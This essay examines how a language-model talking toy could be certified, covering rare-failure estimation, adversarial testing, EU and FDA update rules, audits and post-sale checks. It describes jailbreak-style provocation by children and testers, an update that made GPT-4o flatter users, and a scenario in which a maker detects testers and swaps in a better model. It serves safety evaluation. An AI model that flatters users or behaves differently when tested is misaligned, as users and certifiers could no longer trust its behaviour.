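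Other work from 2026 considers whole replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. With 1,000 replies to each question, the estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), leave the model unaltered. Their method starts many replies and repeatedly shifts effort to the beginnings that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling, on large modern models as well as small ones.

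Importance sampling can still give badly wrong estimates if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original produces, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). For example, a tester who makes the bear talk more about matches may get a good estimate of failures involving matches but learn nothing about those involving berries.

### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

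In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of questions to predict how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to the riskiest question in a much larger set. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each question in the small set, even if the model normally refuses. They then plot the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale, fit a line to them, and extend it to the larger set.

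Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory tests 1,000 questions. The question at the top 1% mark draws a harmful answer once in 10^8 tries, and the one at the top 0.1% mark once in 10^4. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep halving with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2 and then to 1. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would therefore draw a harmful answer about one time in ten, far more often than any question in the original test.

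Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest question in the misuse experiments, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low about a third of the time.

The forecasts assume that test questions and real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where this assumption fails, and the questions in a maker's trial with 50 families might not resemble those children ask on Christmas morning. Because the line is fitted to ten values, a few unusual questions can shift it considerably.

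A certifier could use such estimates to decide where to test more, but it would be unwise to pass a toy based on them. About one forecast in seven would be too high or too low by more than a factor of ten. Most of the methods also need access to the model's internal activity or word probabilities, which a laboratory testing a toy with a rented model may not have. Jones and colleagues showed that repeated sampling can replace the word probabilities, but they needed at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 questions.

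Proving that a toy is too dangerous is easier than proving that it is safe enough. If a model rarely gives harmful replies, plain sampling usually can't show that their probability is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that steers the model towards harmful replies and calculates a mathematically rigorous minimum for their probability. A certifier could fail the bear if that minimum were above the permitted limit, but would need a maximum below the limit to pass it.

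### Provocation a maker should expect

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The AI Act has a similar definition. Neither definition requires the behaviour to be common or sensible.

A curious seven-year-old clearly falls within the definition. She may ask for the matches five times in different words, claim to be a grown-up, or try rude words to see what happens. The children in the toy studies did much the same when a toy misunderstood or refused them, so a maker would be wrong to treat this behaviour as abuse of the product.

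A girl's twelve-year-old brother might try to make her talking bear swear in front of her. He is older than the intended user and is trying to defeat the safeguards, but older brothers are common and often do this. He may also copy a trick from a video. The standard should therefore cover attempts like his and tricks that have already spread online.

A maker has much less reason to expect a household user to be an adult researcher with a week to spare and software that generates thousands of attacks. But her work can change what is foreseeable, because a child may be able to repeat in ten seconds a trick that took an expert a week to find. If the trick is a short sentence that anyone could say, the maker should expect it to reach children once it becomes public. A long string of meaningless symbols, however, would be hard to say aloud to a talking toy bear.

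*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way to measure part of this difference. A conversation that produces harmful output scores higher the less probable it is under a language model, so a short, natural exchange scores lower than a long, contrived one. The score doesn't measure how hard the conversation was to find, so a laboratory would also have to record the expert's time.

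### Why a successful attack has no failure rate

Suppose a program tries 50,000 ways to get a dangerous answer from the bear and 500 succeed. Reporting a failure rate of 1% would be wrong, because the percentage depends on how the program searches, and children don't search that way. A better program might succeed 5,000 times with the same bear, and a worse one might never succeed.

The probability that a child says the exact words is no more useful. If an attack is 12 words long and a child might choose any of 20 words at each point, the chance of that exact sentence is 1 in 20^12, or about one in 4 quadrillion. But thousands of similar sentences might also work, and the tester doesn't know how many.

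Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling can turn any method of finding attacks into an estimate of probability, provided the tester can calculate how much more often the method produces each input than ordinary use does. For the bear, the tester would need to know how often children would say the same thing, which depends on the operational profile. Without that information, a successful attack proves that the failure is possible and may help the maker fix it, but it doesn't show how often families will encounter it.

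### Certifying a family of conversations

A certifier can still get a probability from adversarial testing if it defines a family of conversations and draws from it at random. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this for 68 scenarios involving dangerous chemistry and biology, or cybercrime. For each scenario, they used language models to generate 100 related questions and linked those with similar meanings.

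Wang and colleagues then defined four ways to sample conversations. In one, the questions came in random order, sometimes with added text meant to defeat the safeguards. In two others, each question was related to the one before, and one of these also ended close to the harmful goal. In the last, the simulated attacker tended to move towards the goal when the model answered and away from it when the model refused. They sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and method, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic reply.

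For cybercrime with questions in random order, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1's failure rate ran from 72% to 94%. For Amazon's Nova Premier, it ran from 0 to 7.1%, which is the interval for 50 conversations without a failure. Even with no failures observed, the interval therefore included failure rates of up to about 1 in 14 conversations.

The interval is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to contain the true probability for conversations drawn in exactly that way. This guarantee assumes that the judge is right, because the calculation doesn't correct for the judge's errors. The confidence level also applies to each interval separately. With 68 scenarios and four methods, each model has 272 intervals, and up to about 14 could be expected to miss the true value.

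The interval applies only to conversations within the family, and it depends heavily on which family is chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4 and cybercrime, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions, but 19.5% to 46.7% when the attacker adapted to refusals. *BEAVER* (2025) removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling replies by calculating firm bounds for each prompt. Extending those results to prompts in general still requires drawing the prompts from a defined set.

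Safety is harder to guarantee in longer conversations. If a laboratory knows only that each reply is safe at least 99% of the time, whatever came before, it can guarantee only that about 90% (0.99^10) of ten-turn conversations are safe, and about 61% of fifty-turn ones. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets tighter bounds by grouping similar parts of a conversation and modelling how safety changes from turn to turn. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging whole conversations.

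For the bear, a standard could define one family of test conversations for the seven-year-old and another for her brother. Hers might start from questions that real children have asked about matches, with rules for how she rephrases them after a refusal. His would add dares, lies about his age and tricks found online. If the bear got through 299 conversations drawn from one family without a failure, the laboratory could say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of that family's conversations. Critics could examine the published family and argue that real brothers would try things it leaves out.

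### Possible pass rules for open-ended attacks

Some attackers will go outside any family that a standard defines. The standard could address this by fixing the testing effort. For example, two specialists could have a week with the bear, which would fail if they obtained any reply on a list of serious harms. The cost would be predictable and every maker would face the same test, but the outcome would depend on the specialists and their tools. Jones and colleagues compared spending a fixed computing budget on many attacks from a model that uses little compute or fewer from one that uses more. Neither choice was always better, and they correctly forecast the better one only 63% of the time. Attack tools also improve, so a week of testing in 2027 may achieve more than a week in 2026.

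A severity ceiling would apply however hard the tester had to work. The bear would be allowed to swear under enough provocation, but never to explain how to light a fire. This is probably what most parents care about. But Wang and colleagues assume that any language model will give a catastrophic reply somewhere in a large enough space of conversations. If they are right, a ceiling with no limit on effort would fail every toy that uses a language model, so the ceiling also needs to specify a fixed amount of effort.

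The maker can rule out some outcomes by design. A bear with no web access can't read out a web page, and one with no payment function can't sell a child anything. An inspector can confirm that these functions are absent without estimating a probability. Littlewood and Strigini similarly advise putting safety functions in separate, simple parts. But a model that composes its own sentences can still compose a dangerous one. The maker could use recorded answers for questions about medicines, but the bear might fail to recognize such a question.

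A standard would do best to require designs that rule out as many failures as possible, then, for the rest, limit how serious a failure testers can find with a fixed amount of effort. Assessors should report the result as "two specialists found no serious failure in a week", not as a percentage.

### Failures that no child would meet

Toy makers can object that campaigners provoke failures no child would encounter. An adult who spends an hour steering a toy bear towards sex or violence isn't behaving like a five-year-old, and parents can't learn from the resulting headline how likely the problem is. Jones and colleagues similarly note that a deliberate search can find behaviours too rare to come up in practice.

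The objection is sound when someone presents such results as a failure rate. It is weaker against the tests themselves, because some involved no trick. PIRG's researchers asked toys directly where to find dangerous objects, and several told them. A single failure also disproves a maker's claim that its toy never discusses a subject. For longer or stranger conversations, campaigners could answer the objection by publishing how many attempts they made, how long each took and whether a child could have said the same things, while keeping the most effective wording private.

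The maker can't prove that no child would ever hear such a reply, because no practical test covers as many conversations as children have with the bears in a year.

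## When an update would call for a new assessment

The certificate covers one configuration of the bear, and at least three companies can change that configuration, so the bear a girl talks to in June may differ from the one that passed its tests in March. Suppose that over a year the toy maker adds 20 stories and other small features, the filter's supplier releases four new versions, and the model provider replaces the model twice. That makes 26 updates, or one a fortnight, and any of them could change what the bear tells a child about berries.

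An update can change a model's manner in ways that its developer's tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for flattery.

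### Substantial modification in the AI Act

If the bear counts as high-risk under the AI Act, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after any update that makes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

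Article 43(4) also exempts certain planned changes, but only in systems that "continue to learn" after sale. The maker must have determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file, and Annex IV requires test reports that cover them. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. The bear's memory might fit that description, since the bear adapts its replies to what a child has told it, but an engineer installing a new model does not, because that change isn't automatic. The July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex replaced Article 43(3) but did not change Article 43(4).

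A planned change doesn't require a new assessment, even if the system doesn't learn, because Article 3 excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, supports this reading. In one of its examples, a supplier recalibrates a hospital's risk-scoring model under a plan it had declared in advance, and CERRE considers this unlikely to be a substantial modification.

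One objection to the broader reading is that it would make the exemption for learning systems redundant, and courts usually assume that every provision has an effect. A possible answer is that nobody decides on the individual changes in a learning system, so lawmakers had to make clear that a plan could cover them. The broader reading fits the definition better, but it leaves open how detailed a plan must be. A maker that wrote "we will replace the model from time to time" would in a sense have planned the replacement, but the notified body would have nothing to assess. CERRE treats the replacement of an underlying model as an open question, and the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

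Improvements are also hard to classify. The Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, treats a change as substantial only if it alters the nature of the hazard or increases the risk, and a better filter does neither. The AI Act's definition refers to a change that "affects" compliance, which could include a change for the better, so a maker that fixed a problem might need a new assessment.

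The Blue Guide lets a maker skip tests on aspects of a product that a change doesn't affect, even when the change is a substantial modification. Those aspects are easy to identify when a kettle gets a new handle, but it is much harder to tell which of a language model's answers an update has left unchanged.

### Planned changes to medical devices

American rules for medical devices allow planned changes whether or not the device learns. Under a law passed in 2022, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that engineers make by hand. FDA's 2025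 version keeps the same three parts, which a toy standard could adapt:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example for a new filter in the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes, and how the device should perform after them | A newer version of the same supplier's filter, covering the same subjects |
| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks fixed in advance | 2,995 clean conversations and useful replies to 9 in 10 harmless questions, or the old filter stays |
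| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks | Fewer dangerous answers, but perhaps more refusals when a girl mentions her uncle, so extra tests on disclosures |

The company must follow the plan. If it releases a change that failed the protocol, it will probably need a new application, and the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which may lead to seizure or an injunction. The FDA also recommends that companies state in the labelling that the device has a plan and explain how users will learn about changes.

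Another rule limits gradual drift. Many companies get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. A similar rule for the bear would require comparing each update with the version that passed in March, rather than the one from a fortnight ago.

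Such plans suit narrow changes, but a toy maker can't describe a model that its provider hasn't built. It could promise that any new model would pass the protocol, but running a protocol strict enough to justify the certificate would amount to a full retest.

### Software numbers for cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), on vehicle software updates, links a vehicle's approval to an identifier, the RXSWIN, which the manufacturer gives to the software relevant to that approval. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions the identifier covers, and must assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. This applies both to updates installed in a workshop and to those sent over the air.

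A car can have several of these numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a summary of a working paper on recent amendments, explains that each approval assessed during an update needs its own number unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. The bear could likewise have one number for its conversation and another for its cybersecurity, so a change to its wireless software wouldn't affect the conversation certificate. A parent could read the number in the app and look it up in a public register.

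The number would identify the bear's software but wouldn't show whether it behaves well. A car manufacturer normally decides when its cars get new software. A toy maker that rents a model can assign a new number only if it knows the model has changed, and it is difficult to check which model the bear uses.

### A story, a filter and a model

Three updates show how these approaches differ. The maker adds a bedtime story about a hedgehog that eats red berries, the filter's supplier sends a new version, and the model provider replaces the model.

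| Update | AI Act, if the bear is high-risk | Change plan like the FDA's | Identifier like a vehicle's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story | Probably no new assessment, unless the story affects safety | No plan needed if the story can't significantly affect safety | Unchanged if the maker can show that the approval still holds |
| New filter | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | No new application if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Probably a new number and an extension |
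| New model | Very likely a new assessment, unless the plan was detailed | Probably a new application | New number, and an extension or a new approval |

The story is hard to classify because it seems to be content, like a new page in a picture book, but it may also affect the model's later answers. If the girl asks about the berries in her own garden just after the story, the model may draw on what the hedgehog ate for supper.

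An update to one system can also affect another. In CERRE's hospital example, the recalibrated risk score feeds into a second system, which uses it to set the threshold for warning staff that a patient is getting worse. That second system may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. The bear's filter depends on its model in a similar way. If the laboratory tested the filter on the old model's replies, the new model may phrase a dangerous answer in a way that the filter misses. Hao found that replies from models in the same family resembled each other more than replies from different generations did, so a provider might argue that a small upgrade needs less testing. But even within a family, two models' replies were less alike than two replies from the same model.

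### Checking where an update acted

All these rules work better if someone can show that an update changed only what it was meant to change. Usama and Qadir (2026) developed a test for this in *Where Did the Update Go?* and found that most ordinary updates would fail it.

Before training, the developer describes the questions that the update should affect, called the declared change envelope, and publishes a hash of the description so that nobody can redraw it later. After training, the developer sends questions from outside the envelope to both the old and the new model and counts how often they decide differently. This share is the leakage:

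leakage = (outside questions on which the two models differ) / (all outside questions tested)

The test only compares the models, so nobody has to know the right answers. An improvement outside the envelope therefore also counts as leakage. A developer could get zero leakage by declaring that the update affects everything, so each certificate has to include the share of traffic that the envelope covers.

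The developer can check the results continuously, as with the betting test for the bear. At a limit of 2% and 95% confidence, an update that changes nothing outside its envelope passes after 172 questions, close to the theoretical minimum of 149. A more flexible version, which gives a valid bound for every limit at once, takes 451. In Usama and Qadir's simulation, a developer who instead recalculated an ordinary confidence bound every five questions wrongly certified 33% of updates that were exactly at the limit.

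Most of the experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas. A model's decision on a question is the letter of the answer it ranks highest. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One update trained a model on 2,000 medical questions and another on legal ones. A third taught it the office rule of filing science and technology news under business.

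When Usama and Qadir used LoRA, a common training method that takes little compute, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that these updates changed were within the declared scope. For example, the medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, one of the main models, changed 22.1% of its medical decisions and 9.9% of its other decisions. Medical questions made up only 18.4% of the traffic, so about two thirds of the changed decisions were outside medicine. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points, which would have reassured a developer who looked only at the total, but 7.7% of the decisions there had switched between right and wrong.

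The filing rule shows one way this can happen. "Business" was always option C in the training examples, and more than 80% of the outside decisions that the update changed moved to C, because the model had partly learned to prefer that letter. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 7.9%. Similarly, an update that taught the bear to join in games enthusiastically might make it more enthusiastic about berries.

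Leakage persisted in larger models. At 72 billion parameters, it was about 7% for the medical update and 14% to 15% for the filing rule.

Anchoring worked much better. During training, it penalizes the new model for moving away from the old model's answer probabilities on a sample of ordinary questions. On Qwen, this cut leakage to 1.4–3.3% for the medical update and to less than 2% for the filing rule. Six anchored updates on the two main models were certified as having at most 5% leakage, after 200 to 1,750 questions each. In a later check on questions that Usama and Qadir had held back, 12 of 13 anchored updates made with other training methods or on other model sizes also passed.

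Anchoring removed part of Qwen's small medical gain, and no version of the update to a Mistral model passed reliably. A low average can also hide concentrated damage. One anchored update that replaced facts Qwen had learned leaked only 5.3% overall, but it changed about 90% of the answers to questions about related subjects. The bear's average could likewise be low even if most of the changed answers concerned medicines, so each serious hazard would need its own limit.

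### Why open conversation fails the test

Multiple-choice questions are a long way from a child's conversation. Usama and Qadir therefore also tried 2,000 open-ended chat requests, with another model judging whether each new reply still had substantially the same content:

| What changed | Replies with different substance, Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Only the batch size | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| A tiny random alteration to the model | 23.2% | 27.6% |
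| Ordinary updates | 40% to 45% | 45% to 51% |
| Anchored updates | 23% to 29% | 28% to 40% |

No update earned a certificate, even with a limit of 10%. The unchanged model couldn't have earned one either, because processing its requests in different batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies. The models always chose the most likely word in these tests, so the bear, whose software picks words partly at random, would probably vary more. Usama and Qadir didn't check the judge model against human verdicts, so some of the reported changes may be the judge's mistakes.

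This matters for the sceptic's third premise, that units on sale must stay like the unit in the laboratory. A parent needs the bear to stay within the standard's limit on how often it breaks the safety rules, but doesn't need it to describe a hedgehog the same way twice. If "like" meant giving the same answers, a bear that uses a model on a shared server might not meet the requirement even on the day it passes.

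Safety decisions may vary less than the rest of a conversation. On 720 unsafe requests, changing the batch size altered 0.3% to 1.0% of refusal decisions, and the medical update altered 1.4% to 2.1%. So a laboratory could compare the judge's verdicts on the old and new bears instead of the content of their replies.

Even so, a leakage certificate at 5% would not preserve the bear's original certificate. Suppose the bear originally broke a rule in 0.1% of conversations, and an update changed the verdict in another 5% of conversations outside its envelope. If every change were for the worse, the failure rate would reach 5.1%, or 51 times the limit. The real effect would probably be much smaller, but the leakage test couldn't show that, because it counts good and bad changes alike. Testing for leakage at a limit of 0.1% would take about as many conversations as a full retest.

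Leakage can also accumulate. With a limit of 5% for each update, the guaranteed bound on total change reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about nine months for the bear. Measured drift on the multiple-choice questions was smaller, but still large without anchoring. Four ordinary updates in a row changed 19% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared scopes and 41% of Llama's. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

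A certifier can therefore accept a weaker version of the third premise, but someone has to measure the bear's failure rate again after any update that could affect it. A maker's assurance that an update changes only what the bear says about dinosaurs is poor evidence that its answers about berries have stayed the same.

### Four policies for 26 updates

The bear's limit of 0.1% lets us compare how much testing different policies would require. The full test here is a run of 2,995 clean conversations, and the short test is a run of 299.

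| Policy | Minimum test conversations in a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the certified version | 2,995 | Known faults stay |
| Full retest for every update | 77,870 | Many good updates fail or arrive late |
| Short test for 20 small updates, full test for the other six | 23,950 | A small update may do more than anyone expected |
| Certificate expires after a year | 2,995 | A bad update can run for months |

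Freezing the software is the easiest policy to understand. The bear's software stays as the laboratory tested it, although it still stores new memories of the children. The maker needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the old model running, and families get no improvements until the next assessment.

Ten bears could complete a year's 26 full retests in 27 days. The greater difficulty is that the zero-failure test would reject about seven of the 26 updates even if every version of the bear failed at a tenth of the permitted rate. The betting test would reject about one such update every two years, but it would require a little over 100,000 conversations a year. Each update also gives a bear that fails too often another chance to pass. If all 26 versions were exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passed would be 74%. To keep that chance to 5% over the year, each update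 would have to complete about 6,250 conversations without a failure.

A policy based on risk saves most of this work, but someone has to judge how risky each update is. CERRE suggests classifying changes by whether they affect the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards or the people responsible for oversight. That is a reasonable start, but Usama and Qadir found that a description of an update's subject predicted which decisions outside that subject would change only about as well as chance. An inexpensive trial run of the training usually predicted them well. The laboratory should therefore run its own short comparison before accepting that an update is minor.

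A new filter is fairly easy to compare with the old one because it doesn't alter the model. The laboratory can run replies saved from the last assessment through both filters and list every reply they treat differently. This wouldn't show how the conversation would continue, since a child whose reply from the bear is blocked will say something else. A new model needs the full test, fresh attempts at provocation, and a new check of the judge on transcripts from the updated bear.

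For the hedgehog story, the short test would detect a very large rise in failures, but a story that tripled the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3% would still pass 41% of the time. Several updates that look harmless could also add up, each raising the failure rate too little for a short test to detect. The standard should require a full test after a set number of small updates, or if a short test finds any serious failure.

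An expiry date is a backstop for changes that nobody noticed, but it is weak on its own. If an update two months into the year raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, families would have about 540,000 additional bad conversations before the certificate ran out, unless monitoring between updates caught the problem. The standard would also have to define what expiry means for bears already sold. Shops can stop selling a model whose certificate has expired, but the bears in people's homes will keep talking unless the maker turns their conversation off.

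A mixture is probably best. The maker would freeze the model for a fixed period, release small updates in batches after short tests, and pay for a full retest when the model, filter or main instructions changed. An annual expiry date would force a complete review. Batching would also give a bad version fewer chances to pass by luck.

### When a fix can't wait

Freezing is hardest to defend when someone discovers a dangerous fault. Suppose a video teaches children a phrase that makes the bear explain how to light a match, and they use it in one conversation in 10,000. With 200,000 conversations a day, 20 children a day would hear the instructions. If the laboratory had a three-week queue, 420 would hear them before the approved fix arrived.

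But a hurried fix can also cause harm. If the maker added "Never talk about fire" to the hidden instructions, the bear would change the subject when a boy told it his room was full of smoke. Makers could also easily abuse a rule that let them release any change they called urgent.

A standard could allow the original assessment to approve a few emergency measures, much as an FDA plan approves other changes. The maker could return to an earlier certified version, switch off a function, or have the device give a fixed reply to a particular request. If the request was about matches, the reply might be "Matches can burn you. Leave them alone and tell a grown-up now." The laboratory would test these measures beforehand, including on requests like those a child might make when needing help in a fire. Any other urgent change would need a short test before release and a full one within two weeks.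 If the change failed the full test, the maker would have to withdraw it.

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o problem by returning to an earlier version. This is often the quickest measure because the company already knows how that version behaves. It doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault, and a toy maker can do it only while the provider still runs the old model. The contract should therefore require the provider to keep the previous certified model available for some time after replacing it. If neither version is safe, the bear can play recorded stories instead of conversing until the laboratory has tested a repair.

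## Auditing the maker and checking devices after sale

The invented bear gets 26 updates a year, so the notified body can't check every change. It could rely partly on evidence about behaviour, such as a series of test conversations without failures, and partly on evidence about process, such as who approved an update, which tests they ran and what they did about the failures. Neither fully replaces the other, because a maker with excellent records can still sell a bear that recommends berries, and a careless maker's bear may pass the test conversations by luck.

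### What an auditor would look at

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, sets requirements for an organization's policies, roles and processes, according to *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, a page from the American safety-testing company UL Solutions. Certification would show that a toy maker manages its AI work in an organized way, but it wouldn't cover any particular toy.

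A newer European standard, EN 18286, is more closely tied to product law. It specifies a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonized standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July and that it took effect in October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It gives companies a clearer way to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. EN 18286 doesn't determine what a toy may say, and other standards will have to cover subjects such as risk management and logging.

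CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of *prEN 18286* shows what an audit might examine, though the final text may differ. Suppose an auditor picks the update that added the story about a hedgehog eating red berries. The auditor could ask for the test plan, which must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. The draft requires validation before release even for changes that aren't substantial modifications, so the maker couldn't skip the tests by arguing that a story is only content. The auditor could then check that the results met the limits and that the release's version number leads to the right documents.

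The auditor would also ask about the rented language model. Under the draft, the maker has to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and control what they supply through its own quality system. A toy maker that learns about model changes from its customers would struggle to show that it does this. The draft also requires the maker to review unintended changes, which would include a provider's unannounced update.

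Two features of the draft limit what such an audit can prove. As under the AI Act itself, the maker chooses the numerical limits, so a maker that sets lenient limits could still have faultless records. The draft also defines quality as compliance with legal requirements, which barely cover a toy's conversation.

### Releasing updates without a new product test

Full quality assurance, the route in which a notified body approves the company's system instead of a specimen, would suit frequent updates. The body would approve the maker's release procedure, including its test conversations, judge and pass marks. When the filter's supplier sent a new version, the maker would run the tests, have someone outside the development team review the failures, and release the filter if it passed. The notified body would check the records at its next audit. The maker would have to tell it in advance only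 about changes to the procedure, such as a new judge or a looser pass mark.

The Toy Safety Regulation doesn't offer this route, so EU lawmakers would have to add it before the bear's maker could use it.

There is a good argument for auditing the maker. A laboratory can test only a tiny share of what a toy bear might say, and its results start to go out of date with the next update. The maker is present for every update, sees the complaints and can test a fix the same afternoon. One audit can also cover all of a company's toys. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says EN 18286 turns legal duties into practical processes that auditors can verify, and notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, contributed to it from the beginning.

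The objection is that an audit checks whether the maker follows its procedure, and a procedure that looks sound can still let an unsafe product through. The records of all 26 updates could be in perfect order even if the maker's judge model missed half of the dangerous replies. The GPT-4o update that flattered people is some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's release checks didn't stop it, but OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update quickly, which a company without monitoring might not have done.

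In a worse case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants under an approved quality system while filling many of them with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, and never inspected the business records or had an implant tested. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect business records or test devices unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's newer medical-device rules require unannounced audits that include product tests.

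Fraud on that scale is rare, but an audit can easily miss ordinary lapses too. If the auditor examines 5 of the 26 updates at random and the maker released one without proper tests, the chance of choosing that one is about 19%. If the maker skipped the tests for five updates, the chance of finding at least one is about 69%. No published study appears to compare how often toys from audited and unaudited makers give dangerous answers. Until one does, process audits are better used to decide how often to retest a bear than to replace the retests.

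### UL 3115

The nearest thing to a certificate for a product's AI comes from UL Solutions, whose UL mark appears on many electrical goods. On 31 October 2025 it published UL 3115, an "outline of investigation" for the safety of AI-based products. According to UL Solutions (2025), it writes such outlines to assess new technologies that have no established UL standard, and products that meet one may earn the UL mark. The company said it would test and assess qualities such as robustness, privacy, fairness and safety.

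Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, UL 3115 covers a specific product and its intended use. But much of what it examines is also evidence about process, since the principles it applies to the product include documentation, accountability, human oversight and management of the system over its life.

UL Solutions (2026) awarded the first certificates in March 2026 to an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform from Omniconn. The announcement's headline referred to an "AI Safety Testing Service", and the announcement credited both products with strong transparency, security and human oversight controls.

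In a May 2026 interview, published as UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said it was delivering the service "entirely through document review; physical testing is not taking place". Customers sent in documents showing how they had built their systems. Later in the interview, however, Slone said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the second refers to reviewing tests that customers had run themselves. A document review may reveal a good deal about a building platform with trained operators, but for the bear it would mean that nobody independent of the maker had asked about the berries.

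According to Slone, a certificate shows that a product met defined requirements at one time, "for a specific version and use case", and doesn't imply that the product is free of risk or permanently approved. The company relies on monitoring and recertification to keep up with changes. Under that policy, a certificate for the March version of the bear wouldn't automatically cover the version on sale in June, but a parent who saw the mark on the box would have no reason to suspect this.

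UL Solutions does not appear to have announced any change to the document-only method by early December 2026, or to have certified a talking toy, smart speaker or companion robot under UL 3115. A talking robot could still carry a UL mark for other reasons. UL 3300 (UL, 2020) applies to service, communication, education and entertainment robots and covers matters such as movement, fire, electric shock and the robot's surroundings. In March 2026 the company certified Tally, a robot that scans supermarket shelves, and described the certificate as evidence that a robot can move safely around people (UL Solutions, 2026). A companion robot could pass similar checks and still tell a child where to find matches.

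### What to watch after sale

Surveillance has to find problems that the original assessment missed or that an update introduced. An inspector can take a kettle from a shop and test it again. There are more sources of information about the bear, but each is incomplete.

Transcripts are the most direct source. If 0.1% of conversations contained a failure, a certifier that read a random 3,000 of the six million conversations the hypothetical bears hold in a month would expect to find about three failures. Only transcripts show what real children ask and how the bear answers, but they also raise the most serious privacy problem.

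Complaints cost little to collect, but families make few of them. At the same failure rate, the bears would have 73,000 bad conversations a year. If a parent overheard one in ten of these, and one in 50 of those parents complained, the maker would get 146 complaints a year, or about 12 a month. A jump to 36 a month might mean that the failure rate had tripled, or that a television programme had made parents more alert. Adults also complain only about failures they notice, so the maker is unlikely to receive a complaint that the bear changed the subject when a girl mentioned her uncle.

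Incident reports come later still, after the harm has happened. The draft of EN 18286 gives a maker up to 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents, if the incident has a reasonably plausible link to the AI system. The definition of a serious incident, taken from the AI Act, includes serious harm to property or the environment as well as to health, so a match fire that badly damaged a home would count even if nobody got hurt. But the maker wouldn't have to report the bear's instructions for lighting a match if no harm followed. A standard for toys should therefore also require reports of dangerous answers that caused no harm. Airlines and hospitals already collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

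The certifier can also buy bears and test them again. It has to buy them from ordinary shops and register them under ordinary names, because a maker that recognized a tester's account could send the tester's conversations to a better model. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A toy company could do something similar on its server without altering the toy. A short retest of 299 conversations would probably reveal a rise in the failure rate to 1%, but it is poor evidence of how a bear behaves in a home after it has stored a year of memories.

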